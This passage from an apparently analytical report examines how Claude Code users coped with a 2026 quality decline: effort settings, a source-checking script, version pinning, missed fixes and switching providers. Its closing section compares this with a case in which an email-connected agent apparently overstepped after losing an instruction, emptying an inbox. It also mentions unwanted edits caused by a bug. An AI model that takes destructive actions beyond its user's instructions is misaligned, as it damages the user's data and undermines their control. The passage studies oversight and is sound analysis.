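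Users who disliked the lower default effort level could raise it, at least in the terminal version. One Reddit user found the instruction to write less still present after Anthropic said it had removed it, and wrote a script that runs before the agent edits a file or starts another agent. The script prompts the model to check its sources instead of relying on a plausible guess.

InfoQ treats the user's better results as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression without a comparison is weak evidence. Still, the script has an advantage over most of the workarounds that Windows users adopted, because it adds a check without blocking updates. Its main risk is that it may stay in use after the problem is fixed and make a later version slower or worse.

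Users can also pin a version of a program, which means staying on it and refusing newer ones. Claude Code users had done this before. An earlier bug report on GitHub recommended going back to version 2.1.29 because later versions failed to list all of a user's old sessions. It is unclear how many people, if any, pinned a version because of the March and April changes.

Pinning the program to one version could have made things worse. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101, so a user who noticed the decline in early April and pinned their current version to prevent further damage would have kept the bug. To avoid it, they would have had to return to a version from before 26 March, which required knowing roughly when the trouble began. Anthropic itself took weeks to establish that. Pinning the program also doesn't freeze the model, which runs on the company's servers.

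It is also unclear whether anyone who pinned a version that spring missed a security fix. The risk is easy to see, however, because a person who refuses one change also misses the fixes that come with it, as with bundled Windows updates. Version numbers rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days after 10 April, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new features and fixes together. One of these versions fixed a crash in the dialog that requests permission for an action. The crash was not necessarily a security flaw, but it affected a control that people use to oversee the agent.

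Laurenzo said her team had switched to another provider, according to a report carried by Longport, and several users said online that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Switching coding agents is easier than leaving Windows because the project's files can stay where they are and the new agent receives its own fixes.

There is no public count of users who gave up on Claude Code. Fortune reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the complaints didn't stop the company's growth. But revenue could grow that fast even while many dissatisfied customers were leaving, as long as more new ones arrived.

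### When the agent oversteps and when the vendor changes it

Yue blamed herself, while many Claude Code users blamed Anthropic. This fits the idea that users doubt how an agent works when it oversteps, and doubt whom it serves when the vendor changes it. But Yue also worked in AI safety and had chosen to connect a free, open-source agent to her own email. The Claude Code users were mostly paying for a finished product, and some had complained for weeks before the company confirmed a problem. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each of these differences affected whom people blamed.

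The cases also call for different kinds of checking. Someone who reads each proposed command can reject one that would empty an inbox. The same person could easily miss a change by the vendor that makes the agent slightly less capable, because its commands would still look plausible. To notice the decline, they would have to compare the agent's work over time, as Vanik did, or give it the same test task every week.

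A vendor's change can also cause an agent to overstep. The Claude Code bug removed the model's record of why it had chosen its earlier edits and commands, much as compaction removed Yue's instruction from the conversation. Anthropic says the bug led to some odd choices. A user who saw an unwanted edit during those two weeks had no way of knowing that the company had changed the program, and might have blamed the model or their own instructions.
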